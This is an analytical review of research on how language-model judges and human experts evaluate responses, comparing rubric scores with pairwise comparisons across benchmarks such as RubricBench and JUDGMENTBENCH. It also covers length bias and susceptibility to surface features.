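*Judge Anything* (2025), which tests judges on several kinds of media, also found that detailed criteria helped the scoring of single responses more than comparisons. It attributes this to standard criteria not fitting every pair of outputs equally well. The criteria sometimes made judgments worse, as when a checklist for harmless pictures of guns led Gemini 1.5 Pro to treat the gun itself as harmful. In law, pairwise judging may lose its lead entirely. *SoK* (2026), a review of legal grading, cites a pairwise judge that matched rubric grading of single answers to US exam questions only when it had the rubric too.

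None of these experiments shows criterion checks doing better than pairwise rankings when both formats use the same criteria. Criterion checks do better in IF-RewardBench, but only with a checklist that the pairwise judges lacked. The missing test is to run the same judges again with the checklist in the comparison prompt. The results on single requests suggest that the checklist would help the strongest judges little on those requests, because they already rank the responses about as well without it. It would probably help them more on long conversations and conflicting instructions, where it specifies which constraints apply.

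Such a test would still use labels made from criterion checks, just as the studies of web pages and native-like writing use labels from people who saw both responses. In each case, the format closer to how people had produced the labels did better. Bansal and colleagues found the same pattern when they evaluated reward models with ratings and then with rankings. A fairer test would score both formats against a standard that neither produced, such as responses whose quality is known in advance.

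## Do judges fail at writing the criteria or at applying them?

A wrong pairwise verdict doesn't show why the judge erred. If a judge prefers the 40-word water notice to the trimmed one, it may have overlooked the word limit or miscounted the words. A rubric that mentions the limit would correct only the oversight.

*RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) separated the two failures by keeping the judge the same and changing who wrote the criteria. Its test set has 1,147 pairs with human preference labels, taken from HelpSteer3, PPE and *RewardBench 2*.

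### One judge, three sources of criteria

The researchers kept a pair if it was difficult in at least one of three ways. The prompt could combine several requirements, often including unstated ones. The rejected response could look better than it was because it was at least 1.5 times as long as the chosen one, had better formatting or sounded more confident. Or the pair could require careful reasoning. To find pairs of this third kind, they had judge models write out evaluations and looked for at least two distinct errors, such as an invented step or a forgotten constraint.

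Two annotators independently drafted a rubric for each prompt without seeing either response, so they couldn't tailor the criteria to the winner. A senior reviewer then merged the drafts, keeping only the criteria on which both annotators agreed. Most rubrics have four to six yes-or-no criteria. Some criteria cover requirements that the prompt only implies, such as rest breaks on a walking tour for elderly people.

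Each judge compared the pairs with no rubric, with a rubric it had written from the prompt, and with the human rubric. With either rubric, it marked both responses on every criterion and then had to name a winner, so the test combines criterion checks with a pairwise verdict.

| Judge | No rubric | Own rubric | Human rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 38.8% | 57.8% | 84.9% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 40.2% | 46.7% | 73.4% |
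| GPT-5.1 | 51.5% | 54.6% | 82.9% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 52.0% | 56.4% | 84.7% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 56.4% | 58.0% | 85.3% |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 56.9% | 59.3% | 84.2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 57.3% | 60.4% | 82.5% |

On average, a judge gained 6 points from its own rubric and another 26 from the human one. DeepSeek-V3.2 gained 19 points from its own rubric, far more than average, but more than half of that gain only brought it up to the 50% that guessing would give. Zhang and colleagues conclude that judges fail mainly at writing the criteria, not at applying them.

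Extra computation did not close the gap. GPT-4o-mini scored 48.0% with four sampled rubrics and 46.8% with 32, and repeatedly revising a rubric didn't help either. By contrast, Gemini 3 Flash reached 75.4% with only two criteria drawn at random from the human rubric. *Rubricon* used the same pairs but scored each response separately and dropped pairs whose scores differed by 0.10 or less. With this method, six ways of generating rubrics reached only 52% to 60%, so the low scores don't depend on one prompt or on the pairwise format.

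The most direct evidence comes from a small experiment with people. Two annotators and a Gemini model judged 100 of the pairs, using either the human rubric or one that Gemini had written:

| Who applied the rubric | Human rubric | Gemini's rubric |
|---|---|---|
| People | 92% | 61% |
| Gemini | 83% | 54% |

Switching to Gemini's rubric lowered scores by about 30 points, whether people or Gemini applied it. Having Gemini apply the rubric instead of people lowered scores by 7 to 9 points, a difference that could be largely noise with only 100 pairs. The experiment didn't test people without a rubric, so it doesn't show whether Gemini's criteria made them judge worse than they would have on their own.

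The gap also varies with the kind of task. These are the results for Gemini 3 Flash:

| Domain | Own rubric | Human rubric | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction following | 74.2% | 85.5% | 11.3 points |
| Science and math | 65.2% | 84.4% | 19.2 points |
| Chat | 54.4% | 82.1% | 27.7 points |
| Code | 59.0% | 88.2% | 29.2 points |
| Safety | 25.3% | 91.3% | 66.0 points |

Instruction-following prompts state many of the criteria, so the judge has less to infer than in safety, where many of the right criteria appear nowhere in the prompt. When a user asks for something a model should refuse, a generated rubric tends to list the requested details as requirements, so a refusal fails nearly all of them.

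### What generated rubrics miss and add

One user asked for Java code to convert SQL database queries into queries for MongoDB, a different kind of database, in "all the cases". The human rubric required the response to acknowledge that this isn't realistic, say which queries it would support and write code for those. The generated rubric required the code to handle "all the cases" and added demands the user hadn't made, such as using a particular software library and design pattern.

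One response offered a partial converter and claimed that it handled everything. The other explained why a complete converter was infeasible and proposed a limited one. The human rubric favored the honest response. Under the generated rubric, the judge accepted the misleading response and rejected the honest one as incomplete. The judge applied these criteria correctly, since the honest response did not cover every case.

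In a less clear-cut example, a user asked what "120000 for 30 year" would yield in savings but gave no interest rate. The human rubric requires the response to ask for the rate and not calculate with a guessed one. The generated rubric checks the arithmetic, so it favors a response that assumes 3%. Some users would presumably be happy with a calculation with a clearly stated assumption, and a different annotator might have written a rubric that allowed it.

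Zhang and colleagues measured such differences across the test set by matching generated criteria with human ones. Five generation methods recovered 26% to 54% of the human criteria. Between 54% and 76% of their criteria matched no human criterion, and Zhang and colleagues call these "hallucinated".

The label "hallucinated" is too harsh, because two criteria match only if they would accept and reject essentially the same responses. Suppose the human rubric for the water notice has the criterion "gives the day and the hours" and a generated rubric splits it into "gives the day" and "gives the hours". Neither half matches, so the human criterion counts as missed and both generated ones count as hallucinated, even though the two rubrics require the same thing. A valid requirement that the human annotators left out would also count as hallucinated.

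Zhang and colleagues also had Claude Haiku 4.5 rate how necessary each criterion was. It gave the lowest grade, for irrelevant or invented criteria, to 17.9% of generated criteria and 10.1% of human ones. Generated rubrics therefore contain more padding, but far less than one would infer from the matching figures. The accuracy gap doesn't depend on the matching, because it comes from the verdicts.

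Comparing the rankings that rubrics produce avoids the problem of wording. Rubrics from the best generator that Chen and colleagues trained agreed with the experts' rubrics on 60.9% of pairs. That figure seems to count ties as disagreements, because several other generators scored below 50% even though their rankings correlated positively with the experts'. Kendall's tau-b, which allows for ties, was 0.370 for the trained generator and 0.352 for GPT-5.2. The trained generator's rubrics are about twice as long as GPT-5.2's, so they may simply produce fewer ties.

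The two rubrics agreed less often on how to order good responses. When Chen and colleagues kept only the three responses that each expert rubric scored highest, the share of pairs that both rubrics put in the same order fell from 60.9% to 47.1%. The same judge applied both rubrics, so the disagreement comes mainly from the criteria and their weights.

The training method needs no human labels once the model has learned the basic task from examples. The model writes eight rubrics for a prompt, and another language model writes a response guided by each one. A rubric earns a high reward if its response also does well under the other seven. This favors broad rubrics over narrow ones, but it can't add a criterion missing from all eight. If every rubric assumed a complete SQL converter, the training would presumably reinforce the mistake.

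All these comparisons treat the human rubric as the standard, but human rubrics have faults too. *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment* found that 10 of 48 expert-written rubrics gave more weight to less essential criteria, although simulated experts decided what was essential. *Rubricon* excluded the chemistry part of one expert-written test set because its criteria were vague or inconsistent about numerical precision. It also found that physicians' own answers to HealthBench prompts did not score highly under the physicians' rubrics.

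### Errors that remain with a human rubric

Even with the human rubric, six of the seven judges chose the wrong response on 15% to 18% of pairs. Zhang and colleagues describe typical errors but don't report how often each kind occurred.

In some cases the judge let other strengths outweigh a binding requirement. One human-written rubric required a complete replacement for a function that places planets at random positions. One response supplied it, while the other supplied only a fragment but explained the problem better. The judge noted that the fragment failed the requirement but chose that response for its explanation.

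In other cases the judge changed the relative importance of the criteria. For example, one prompt asked for a screenplay about a real quarterback from the National Football League (NFL), and the rubric treated both the format and the real player as essential. One response was a screenplay about a fictional quarterback. The other named a real quarterback but put him in college football, and it wasn't a screenplay. The judge decided both failed the NFL requirement and chose the screenplay because it met four of the five criteria.

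The judge also invented a criterion when the rubric did not separate the responses. Two answers to a question about hydration both met every criterion, and the judge picked one for being closer to "healthy hydration practices", which the rubric didn't mention. The prompt allowed only "A" or "B", so the judge had to find a reason to prefer one, whereas a rubric score would have recorded a tie.

Not all of these are purely errors of application. A judge that counts four criteria out of five is applying equal weights, and it has no basis for weighting one criterion above the rest unless the rubric specifies this. Zhang and colleagues suggest marking criteria as hard or soft, or giving explicit weights, which would change the rubric rather than the judge. *Are We Grading Properly?* (2026) likewise classes "low signal", where responses of different quality get nearly equal scores, as a fault of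 the rubric. The planet case is more clearly an error of application, since the judge recognized the failure and overrode it.

A clear rubric can also be hard to apply. On RubricEval's hard cases, GPT-4o did little better than guessing even though it was given the criterion. The high scores with human rubrics therefore show that judges apply those rubrics well enough to pick most winners, but not that they are reliable on every criterion.

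### Pairs that were not chosen to mislead

The way Zhang and colleagues chose their pairs lowers the scores judges get without a rubric. A judge that relies on appearance will do worse than chance if the rejected response is longer, neater or more confident. Without a rubric, DeepSeek-V3.2 was right on only 26.5% of the chat pairs. Almost any rubric that draws attention away from appearance would help. The selection also favors prompts with unstated requirements, where a well-chosen criterion is especially useful.

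Yue and colleagues tested rubrics that judges had written themselves, using the original RewardBench and *RewardBench 2* without its ties domain. Neither set was filtered in this way to make surface judgment fail.

| Judge | *RewardBench 2*, no rubric | *RewardBench 2*, own rubric | RewardBench, no rubric | RewardBench, own rubric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 57.0% | 50.6% | 82.4% | 78.0% |
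| Qwen3-8B, reasoning mode | 67.6% | 60.6% | 90.1% | 84.0% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 77.2% | 75.8% | 91.7% | 90.3% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 68.3% | 68.7% | 89.7% | 88.0% |

These judges usually did worse when they wrote a rubric first. Without one, the strongest already judge about 90% of the RewardBench pairs correctly, so even a perfect rubric could add only about 10 points. The 26-point advantage of human rubrics therefore applies to difficult pairs and can't be used to estimate how much they would help on typical ones.

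The pattern across domains is similar to RubricBench's. On *RewardBench 2*, Qwen3-8B's own rubrics lowered its accuracy on safety from 69.6% to 41.1%, but raised it on instruction following from 30.0% to 34.7%. DeepSeek-V4-Flash lost 7 points on safety and gained 12 on instruction following. The instruction-following results come from only 60 prompts, so the gains may be partly noise.

Yue and colleagues sampled 200 wrong verdicts from each of the five domains, all made by Qwen3-8B using rubrics it had written itself. DeepSeek-V4-Flash sorted them by cause using RIFT, a taxonomy of rubric faults, with an added category for failures that the rubric did not cause. Missing criteria accounted for 34.2%, and criteria that were misaligned or too rigid for 24.1%. In many of the math and instruction-following failures, the rubric was not at fault. It called for checking the answer, but the judge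 failed to do so correctly.

These percentages probably overstate the role of missing criteria. Once a verdict is known to be wrong, it is easy to name a criterion that would have favored the other response. Qwen3-8B would also have made some of these errors without a rubric, but the analysis includes no comparison with its errors in that setting.

Yue and colleagues blame the rubric faults mainly on writing criteria from the prompt alone, without seeing how the responses differ. That can't be the whole explanation, because the human annotators for RubricBench didn't see the responses either. *Are We Grading Properly?* also defines a missing criterion as a checkable requirement that the prompt implies, so a careful writer could include it without seeing any response.

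The judging instructions that Yue and colleagues wrote for each domain raised DeepSeek-V4-Flash's score on *RewardBench 2* from 68.3% to 86.8%, and on the benchmark's safety domain from 68.0% to 96.4%. The model could evidently apply the right safety standard once it was given one. But the instructions also cover the order of steps and how to weigh competing priorities, so missing criteria may not have been the only problem. Instructions written for one domain don't always work in another. In one test, those developed for the "focus" domain lowered accuracy on factuality by about a fifth of its original level.

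### When models write better rubrics

A model's rubrics for the same prompt can differ widely in quality. *C2* tested this on the hard comparisons in RM-Bench, where the rejected response has the more elaborate style. The researchers trained two small models as pairwise judges, and the original version of each model wrote five rubrics per prompt. GPT-5 graded the rubrics, and the table covers 300 examples that had at least one good rubric and one poor one.

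| Rubric | Tulu3-8B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50.3% | 61.0% |
| Random | 48.3% | 62.4% |
| Rated good | 58.5% | 74.7% |
| Rated poor | 39.6% | 49.3% |

On average, a random rubric makes almost no difference, but some rubrics help a lot and others hurt a lot. The good rubrics may look better than they are, because GPT-5 knew which response was correct when it graded them, and it graded them partly on how well they distinguished that response from the other. A judge in actual use wouldn't know which response was correct.

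*C2* then trains a judge to reject bad rubrics. It measures a rubric's effect by the judge's margin, the logarithm of the probability it gives the correct response minus that of the wrong one:

$$m(r)=\log p(\text{correct}\mid r)-\log p(\text{wrong}\mid r)$$

A rubric $r$ counts as helpful if $m(r)>\max(0,m_\emptyset)$ and misleading if $m(r)<\min(0,m_\emptyset)$, where $m_\emptyset$ is the margin without a rubric. Suppose a judge gives the correct response a probability of 60% without a rubric. A rubric that raises this to 80% is helpful, and one that lowers it to 30% is misleading. One that lowers it to 55% is neither, because the judge still prefers the correct response but with less confidence.

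In 16 attempts per example, Tulu3-8B wrote at least one helpful and one misleading rubric for 4,903 of 5,000 examples. Some of this is probably luck, since a weak judge's verdicts shift easily. The result still suggests that the model can often write useful criteria but doesn't reliably distinguish them from misleading ones. The "helpful" and "misleading" labels also depend on the judge, so a rubric that helps one model may mislead another.

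*C2* uses the most helpful and most misleading rubrics to train both a rubric writer and a judge. The judge first decides whether a rubric is helpful, and if not, it compares the responses without one. Across four test sets, Qwen3-8B averaged 74.7% with ordinary judge training, 75.6% when it also used its own rubrics, 78.5% with *C2*, and 78.4% with rubrics from a model four times as large. The weaker Tulu3-8B averaged 58.3% with *C2* and 70.4% with the larger model's rubrics.

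On RubricBench, a judge reaches 59.0% with its own rubrics and 83.1% with human ones. *Support Vector Rubrics* nearly eliminates this gap by selecting rubrics according to how well they separate hard pairs of responses, which brings the same judge within 0.3 points of its result with human rubrics. GPT-5.4 reaches only 60.3% with its own rubrics. Human rubrics still have an advantage on safety, where they capture rare distinctions such as when to refuse.

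The gap is therefore not a fixed limit on what models can write. But the human annotators worked from the prompt alone, while this method learned from comparisons between responses. *Rubricon* also uses sample responses. It favors criteria that a stronger model's responses meet more often than a weaker model's, but it reached only 59.8%. Knowing which model is stronger seems a poor substitute for learning from difficult comparisons.

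## When experts use both formats, which one tracks quality?

In 1927 the psychologist L. L. Thurstone argued that people are better at comparing two things than at giving each an absolute value. Pollitt (2012), in *Comparative judgement for assessment*, applied the idea to exams. Pollitt notes that marking is little more than two centuries old, and assumes that earlier examiners judged a piece of work as a whole. In comparative judgment, examiners see two essays at a time and pick the better one. A statistical model, usually Bradley-Terry, turns many such verdicts into a score for each essay.

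Whitehouse and Pollitt (2012), in *Using adaptive comparative judgement to obtain a highly reliable rank order*, had 23 teachers and examiners compare 564 geography essays and reported a reliability of 0.97, where 1 would mean no random error. Their method was adaptive, meaning that it mostly paired essays that earlier verdicts suggested were similar in quality (*The reliability of adaptive comparative judgment*). Benton and Gallacher (2018), in *Is comparative judgement just a quick form of multiple marking?*, give a reason to distrust such figures. On the same 150 English essays, the reported reliability was 0.97 for adaptive pairs and 0.72 for random ones, yet the scores from adaptive pairs predicted the students' other English results less well.

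Benton and Gallacher also tested whether the act of comparing helps. Seventeen examiners had marked each of the 150 essays out of 40, giving overall scores rather than criterion checks. Benton and Gallacher took the random pairs from the comparison study and replaced each verdict with the essay that one of these examiners had marked higher. Scores from the rebuilt comparisons correlated with the students' English coursework at 0.562, against 0.572 for real comparisons and 0.482 for a single examiner's marks. With English literature results, the figures were 0.650, 0.611 and 0.540. Putting two essays side by side therefore added nothing measurable, and the advantage over single marking came from having about 13 judgments per essay and a model to combine them.

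Supporters of rubrics also care about the reasons for a judgment. Walland and Benton (2026), in *Multiple marking methods as alternatives to single marker analytical essay marking*, told examiners in their comparison task that a gut reaction was fine and needed no justification. A student who asks why an essay did badly learns nothing from a verdict like that. The researchers also designed a compromise, in which examiners give one level for content and organization and another for technical accuracy, without choosing an exact mark within each level. They hoped to save enough time for several examiners to mark each essay.

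### Thirty legal tasks at three levels of quality

In *JUDGMENTBENCH* (2026), researchers at Stanford University and the companies Snorkel AI and Harvey had lawyers use both formats on the same kind of work. The researchers scored both formats against a standard that neither had produced. The experiments on web pages and native-like writing had no such standard.

The study used 30 tasks from Harvey's collection of typical law-firm work, such as revising an indemnification clause in the client's favor. Legal experts had written a rubric of 2 to 26 criteria for each task. The rubrics award points for content, structure and style and deduct points for faults such as invented facts. A rubric score is the total of the points from these criterion checks, although lawyers could give partial points on some criteria.

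Claude Opus 4.6 wrote all the responses, 50 per task at each of three quality levels. Its prompt listed six dimensions of quality (analytical depth, precision, completeness, clear reasoning, judgment and nuance) and set all six to "excellent", "good" or "intermediate". A lawyer with over 30 years of experience had reviewed several ways to vary the quality and found that this one realistically reflected differences in junior lawyers' work.

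Fifty-one lawyers with a median of ten years' experience took part. For each task, a lawyer received one response from each level and either scored all three with the rubric or compared the three possible pairs, with no ties allowed. The lawyers switched formats after each task and produced 1,539 rubric scores and 1,530 comparisons.

| Measure | Comparisons | Rubric scores |
|---|---|---|
| Mean rank correlation with the intended order | 0.908 | 0.150 |
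| Pairs of levels in the intended order, lawyers pooled | 91% | 57% |
| Pairs of responses in the intended order, one lawyer at a time | 66.9% | 54.2% |
| Median time per comparison or score | 1.92 minutes | 4.74 minutes |

No lawyer judged the same task in both formats, so the study can't show whether a lawyer's rubric scores contradict that lawyer's own preferences. It also can't compare how well lawyers agree in each format, because they mostly saw different responses. More than one lawyer scored the same response in 206 cases, with moderate agreement (0.442), but only three comparisons were judged by more than one lawyer.

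### Why the gap shrinks for single judgments

Comparisons lead rubric scores by 0.758 on rank correlation, with a 95% interval of 0.494 to 1.021, but by only 12.7 percentage points on win rate, with an interval of 6.7 to 18.6. The win rate is how often a single lawyer puts the response from the higher level first, with equal rubric scores earning half credit. The two leads differ mainly because the rank correlation uses pooled verdicts. The researchers combined all the verdicts on a task, about 17 for each pair of levels, and checked the resulting order of the three levels.

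A majority of lawyers picks the intended response much more reliably than a single lawyer does. If 17 lawyers each pick it with a probability of 0.669, and their errors are independent, the majority is right 93% of the time, close to the 91% in the table. Independence seems a fair assumption, because two lawyers who compared the same pair of levels on the same task agreed 55.3% of the time, and independent verdicts of that accuracy would agree 55.7% of the time.

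Rank correlation is also a coarse measure with only three levels. Unless levels tie, each task's correlation can only be 1, 0.5, −0.5 or −1, so swapping two neighboring levels in a perfect ranking lowers it from 1 to 0.5. Random orders would average 0, with a standard error of about 0.13 over 30 tasks, so the rubric's 0.150 is hard to distinguish from chance.

Which figure matters depends on how many judgments someone can collect. A benchmark with 17 experts per task can rely on the pooled order. But a reward model often learns from one preference label per pair, and a third of labels like these would contradict the intended order.

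Pooling can also make absolute grades more reliable. *SoK* cites a 1968 study in which 17 US law professors graded the same essays without a scoring guide. A single professor's grades had a reliability of 0.58, while the average of all 17 reached 0.96. But in *JUDGMENTBENCH*, pooling raised the rubric's share of correctly ordered pairs only from 54% to 57%. Averaging more lawyers' scores can reduce random error, but it doesn't separate the three levels if the rubric gives them all about the same expected score.

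### Length gives the level away

In 99.3% of the pairs, the higher-level response was longer. A typical "excellent" response was twice as long as an "intermediate" one. Always choosing the longer response would have recovered the intended order far better than the lawyers did, so matching that order is weak evidence of legal judgment.

The lawyers clearly didn't judge by length alone, but they may have relied partly on it. In half the pairs, the longer response had at least 595 more words. Benton and Gallacher's examiners took 3.5 minutes to compare two essays totalling about 1,000 words. At that pace, reading 595 words would take about two minutes, slightly more than the lawyers' median time for a whole comparison. Each response appeared in two comparisons, so the lawyers could work partly from memory, but they probably skimmed in many cases.

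The researchers tested the effect of length directly. They kept the "excellent" response and had the model rewrite the weaker one so that it was longer by about as much as it had previously been shorter. Twelve of the original lawyers then judged 300 of these new pairs. They had preferred the "excellent" response in 70.3% of the original comparisons, but now preferred it in only 43.7%. To separate length from everything else, the researchers used a simple model:

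$$p_{\text{before}}=0.5+Q+L,\qquad p_{\text{after}}=0.5+Q-L$$

Here $L$ is the advantage associated with being longer and $Q$ is the rest. The two win rates give 13.3 points for $L$ and 7.0 for $Q$, so about two thirds of the original advantage over chance was associated with length. The model predicts that lawyers would prefer the "excellent" response 57.0% of the time if the responses were equally long. This estimate is rough, with a 95% interval for $Q$ from 0.7 to 13.2 points.

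This doesn't prove that the lawyers were biased toward length, since a longer memo may contain more useful analysis, and a weak response may improve when the model has to extend it. But 57.0% is not far above the 54.2% that rubric scores achieved in the main study. Nobody scored the lengthened responses with the rubrics, so it's unclear how much of the gap between the formats would remain if length didn't reveal the level. Comparison doesn't always favor length more than scoring does. Benton and Gallacher found about the same relationship between length and score in both formats, and very long essays did no better than those of average length.

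The results by experience also raise doubts about the intended order of the levels. Lawyers with 4 to 7 years of practice picked the response from the higher level in 74.3% of comparisons, while those with at least 20 years did so in 55.7%. If the levels measured quality well, senior lawyers should pick the higher one at least as often. The most senior group had only seven members, so the gap may be due to chance, but they may also have valued brevity.

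Another objection is that the prompts raised or lowered all six dimensions together, whereas a real memo may be thorough but imprecise. To address this, the researchers generated responses with mixed profiles and had GPT-5.4 judge 1,500 pairs. It picked the response with the higher average profile 58% of the time when it compared the two directly and 45% when it scored them with a rubric. That 13-point gap was not detectably different from the gap for neighboring levels in the main study. This weakens the objection for model judges, but no lawyers judged the mixed profiles.

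### What the rubrics counted

The rubrics may have performed poorly because they mostly measured things that the levels didn't change. The researchers compared lawyers' scores on each criterion that awards points:

| Levels compared | Higher level gets more points | Equal | Higher level gets fewer points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Excellent and good | 13.3% | 75.7% | 11.1% |
| Good and intermediate | 13.1% | 75.2% | 11.7% |
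| Excellent and intermediate | 14.1% | 75.4% | 10.5% |

About three quarters of the comparisons were ties, and the rest favored the higher level only slightly. The lawyers' scores were spread across the available range, so the rubrics weren't simply too easy. In a sample of five rubrics, 67 of the 84 criteria matched at least one of the six dimensions, but mostly completeness. As with the web pages, the criteria may have missed differences of degree, such as whether a response analyzed a clause carefully or only mentioned it briefly.

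Deductions caused a different problem for GPT-5.4. The average score it gave for required content rose from 9.4 points at the lowest level to 9.9 and 10.3 at the two higher levels, but its average deductions also rose, from 1.9 to 2.3 and 3.0. This left the net scores almost the same, at 7.5, 7.6 and 7.3. Longer responses probably contained more for it to penalize. When the researchers ignored deductions, the share of level pairs that GPT-5.4 ordered correctly rose from 37% to 71%. The lawyers' share rose only from 57% to 60%.

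All eight language models tested did better with comparisons than with rubrics. GPT-5.4 put 59.9% of pairs in the intended order by comparing them and 42.7% by rubric score, while the figures for Claude Opus 4.8 were 89.0% and 46.5%. Claude's 89.0% is well above the lawyers' 66.9%, but counting words would have scored even higher, so the result doesn't show that Claude is a better judge of legal work.

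### The case for keeping rubrics

The researchers defend using prompts to vary quality. If they had used work by junior and senior lawyers, they would have needed a way to establish how good each piece was, which is the problem they set out to study. Benchmarks also increasingly assess models, so differences between model-written responses may be the relevant ones. The researchers concede that other rubrics might have done better.

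They recommend comparisons as the default for legal benchmarks, and rubrics where people need to know why one response is better or want to check the verdict on each criterion. They also suggest giving experts the rubric as a guide while they compare. Using rubrics for diagnosis and comparisons for ranking makes sense, but the length experiment weakens the argument for making comparisons the default.

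*SoK* makes a different recommendation for exams. It calls pairwise comparison the strongest challenge to rubrics, but only for ordering answers by quality. It objects that nobody had validated the rubrics in *JUDGMENTBENCH* against graded answers, and that real answers differ in which issues they cover, a difference that rubrics capture. *SoK* focuses mainly on grades that students can contest. German examination law entitles candidates to the essential reasons for a grade, and a preference alone gives no reasons. A student's rank also depends on who else took the exam.

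Evidence from real exams is more favorable to rubrics. GPT-5 graded 205 student scripts from the four US law-school finals discussed earlier, where pairwise judging did no better than rubric grading. Its grades correlated with the professor's at 0.78 to 0.93 when it had the professor's rubric and at 0.66 to 0.80 when it had an open-ended prompt. Using the professor's own grades as the standard probably helped the rubric, which described what that professor was looking for.

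Rubric grading can also miss a fatal error. *SoK* describes a Polish study in which a model was given an exam committee's criteria and the correct legal analysis, then graded three model-written court judgments. It gave them 85 to 90 points out of 100, although the committee had failed all three with scores of 8 to 37.

### When an expert's preference is the wrong label

Testers often validate an automatic metric by checking whether it agrees with experts' preferences. In *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation*, Hwang, Naik and colleagues (2026) examined this practice using ScholarQA-CS2, a benchmark of long reports that answer computer science questions. A language model judges each report on four measures. Answer recall is the share of a rubric's key points that the report covers, so it resembles a rubric score. Answer relevance is the share of paragraphs that address the question. Citation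 precision is the share of citations that support their claims, and citation recall is the share of claims that the citations fully support. The report's overall score is the average of the four measures.

Five experts ranked reports from six systems, three at a time, which gave 600 pairs with two expert verdicts each. The experts agreed with each other on 55.0% of pairs, and the judge agreed with them on 51.6%. These figures understate agreement because they count a tie from one side and a winner from the other as a disagreement. With half credit for such cases, agreement between experts rises to 82.9%. The experts spent 45 to 50 minutes on each set of three reports, so haste probably doesn't explain their disagreements.

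As with the lawyers, averaging made the results look better. Kendall's tau-b between the judge's scores and the experts' preferences was 0.25 for individual reports but 0.40 for the ranking of the six systems. Where the experts agreed, it was 0.36 for reports and 0.60 for systems. The system-level figures are imprecise because six systems make only 15 pairs. Leaving out one system, Elicit, raised them from 0.40 to 0.70 and from 0.60 to 1.00.

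In two smaller experiments, experts also rated the qualities that the judge measures. They rated answer recall, for example, on a five-point scale, which gives an overall score for that quality rather than a criterion check. Experts chose questions in or near their field in the first experiment (60 pairs) and wrote questions on topics they knew very well in the second (75 pairs). Each cell gives the judge's agreement with the experts in the first experiment, then in the second.

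| Judge's measure | Agreement with overall preference | Agreement with the rating of the same quality |
|---|---|---|
| Answer recall | 25.0% / 25.3% | 58.3% / 60.0% |
| Answer relevance | 31.7% / 22.7% | 43.3% / 54.7% |
| Citation precision | 53.3% / 49.3% | 50.0% / 50.7% |
| Citation recall | 43.3% / 49.3% | 63.3% / 53.3% |

The judge's scores for answer recall agree with experts' own ratings of recall more than twice as often as they agree with preferences. Someone who tested the scores only against preferences would conclude that the judge was very bad at measuring recall. Hwang and colleagues therefore recommend using preferences to compare whole systems, and separate labels for each quality to test a specific metric. By the same reasoning, a judge's criterion checks need to be tested against labels for those criteria.

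The experts also differed in what they valued. One expert's preferences mostly followed their own ratings of relevance and recall, while another gave much more weight to citation recall and relevance. Combining their preferences into one label hides these differences.

The judge didn't agree more often with experts who knew more about the questions. Its overall score matched experts' preferences on 65.0% of pairs when the questions were in or near their field, but on 57.3% when they had written the questions themselves. With so few pairs, the drop may be noise. Hwang and colleagues think it suggests that model judges evaluate more like a general researcher than a specialist, and they suggest choosing annotators according to whose judgment the metric should reproduce.

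## Which format is easier to mislead?

The lawyers who compared memos seem to have rewarded length along with quality. Language-model judges also respond to surface features, and in *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025), Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues tested whether the format affects this. They added an irrelevant feature to the response that a judge had ranked lower. The judge's preference reversed in about 35% of cases when it compared the two responses directly, but in only 9% when it scored each one separately.

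### Rewriting the losing response

The responses came from MT-Bench, a set of 80 open-ended questions with answers from six language models. Four judges from the Llama and Qwen families first gave their preferences. Another model then rewrote the lower-ranked response to sound more assertive, more learned or more flattering, with instructions to keep all facts and figures the same and leave any errors in place. A flip meant that the judge now preferred the rewritten response.

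For direct comparisons, the judge chose A, B or a tie. For separate scores, it rated each response from 1 to 7, and the higher score decided the preference. All three features had nearly the same effect, and the two large judges flipped their preferences about as often as the two small ones.

A response counts as "worse" only because the judge first ranked it lower. Some of those first verdicts may have been wrong, and some readers might find the more learned version better. The procedure also has no neutral rewrite for comparison, so some of the flipped verdicts may have been close calls that any rewording would have changed.

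A second experiment used a more objective standard. Each of its 400 prompts included three formatting instructions that a script could check, such as writing exactly three paragraphs. Judges had to consider only the formatting. One response followed all three instructions, while others broke one, two or all three. When the faulty responses had an ordinary tone, judges usually identified the compliant one, whether they compared responses or scored them separately. When the faulty responses sounded assertive, comparisons became much less accurate, especially if those responses broke only one or two instructions. The accuracy of the separate scores hardly changed.

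### Robust scores or coarse ones

A score that doesn't change may be robust, or the scale may be too coarse to register a difference. When both responses followed every instruction and differed only in tone, the separate scores tied in 85% to 93% of cases, compared with 2% to 7% for direct comparisons. Ties are correct here, but a judge that gave every decent response a 6 would produce just as many.

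The flip rate has a similar weakness. Suppose a judge scores response A at 6 and response B at 5, and an assertive rewrite of B raises its score to 6. The rewrite has influenced the judge, but the result is a tie and doesn't count as a flip. If a judge compares responses directly and almost never calls a tie, almost any change in its verdict counts as a flip.

The formatting experiment is therefore better evidence of robustness than the 9% figure. The separate scores distinguished compliant responses from faulty ones, even when the tone changed. If the scores had merely been coarse, those responses would often have tied also.

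### Analyzing each response before comparing

Jeong, Park and colleagues (2024), in *The Comparative Trap*, had already found that comparing responses makes judges more easily misled by how a response looks, but only on some kinds of pairs. They used 319 adversarial pairs from the test set LLMBar, in which the wrong response looks polished but departs from the instruction, and 1,131 human judgments of ordinary MT-Bench pairs. The table shows how often the judges agreed with the human labels.

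| Judge | Adversarial, separate scores | Adversarial, comparison | Ordinary, separate scores | Ordinary, comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 52.4% | 36.1% | 51.6% | 60.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 78.1% | 68.0% | 61.7% | 67.2% |
| GPT-4 | 82.8% | 77.7% | 54.6% | 67.9% |
| GPT-4o | 87.8% | 85.9% | 52.3% | 69.4% |

All four judges did better with separate scores on the adversarial pairs and with comparisons on the ordinary ones. The gap on adversarial pairs shrinks from 16 points for GPT-3.5-Turbo to 2 for GPT-4o, so stronger judges may be harder to mislead in this way. Ties probably explain part of the gap on ordinary pairs, because the scores there were whole numbers. On the adversarial pairs, the researchers averaged the possible scores, weighted by their probabilities, which makes ties rare.

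They also read the judge's explanations for 100 wrong comparisons. In 64 of them, the judge accurately described the weakness of the response it chose but gave the flaw too little weight. The judge in RubricBench made the same kind of error when it chose an incomplete function because it came with a better explanation.

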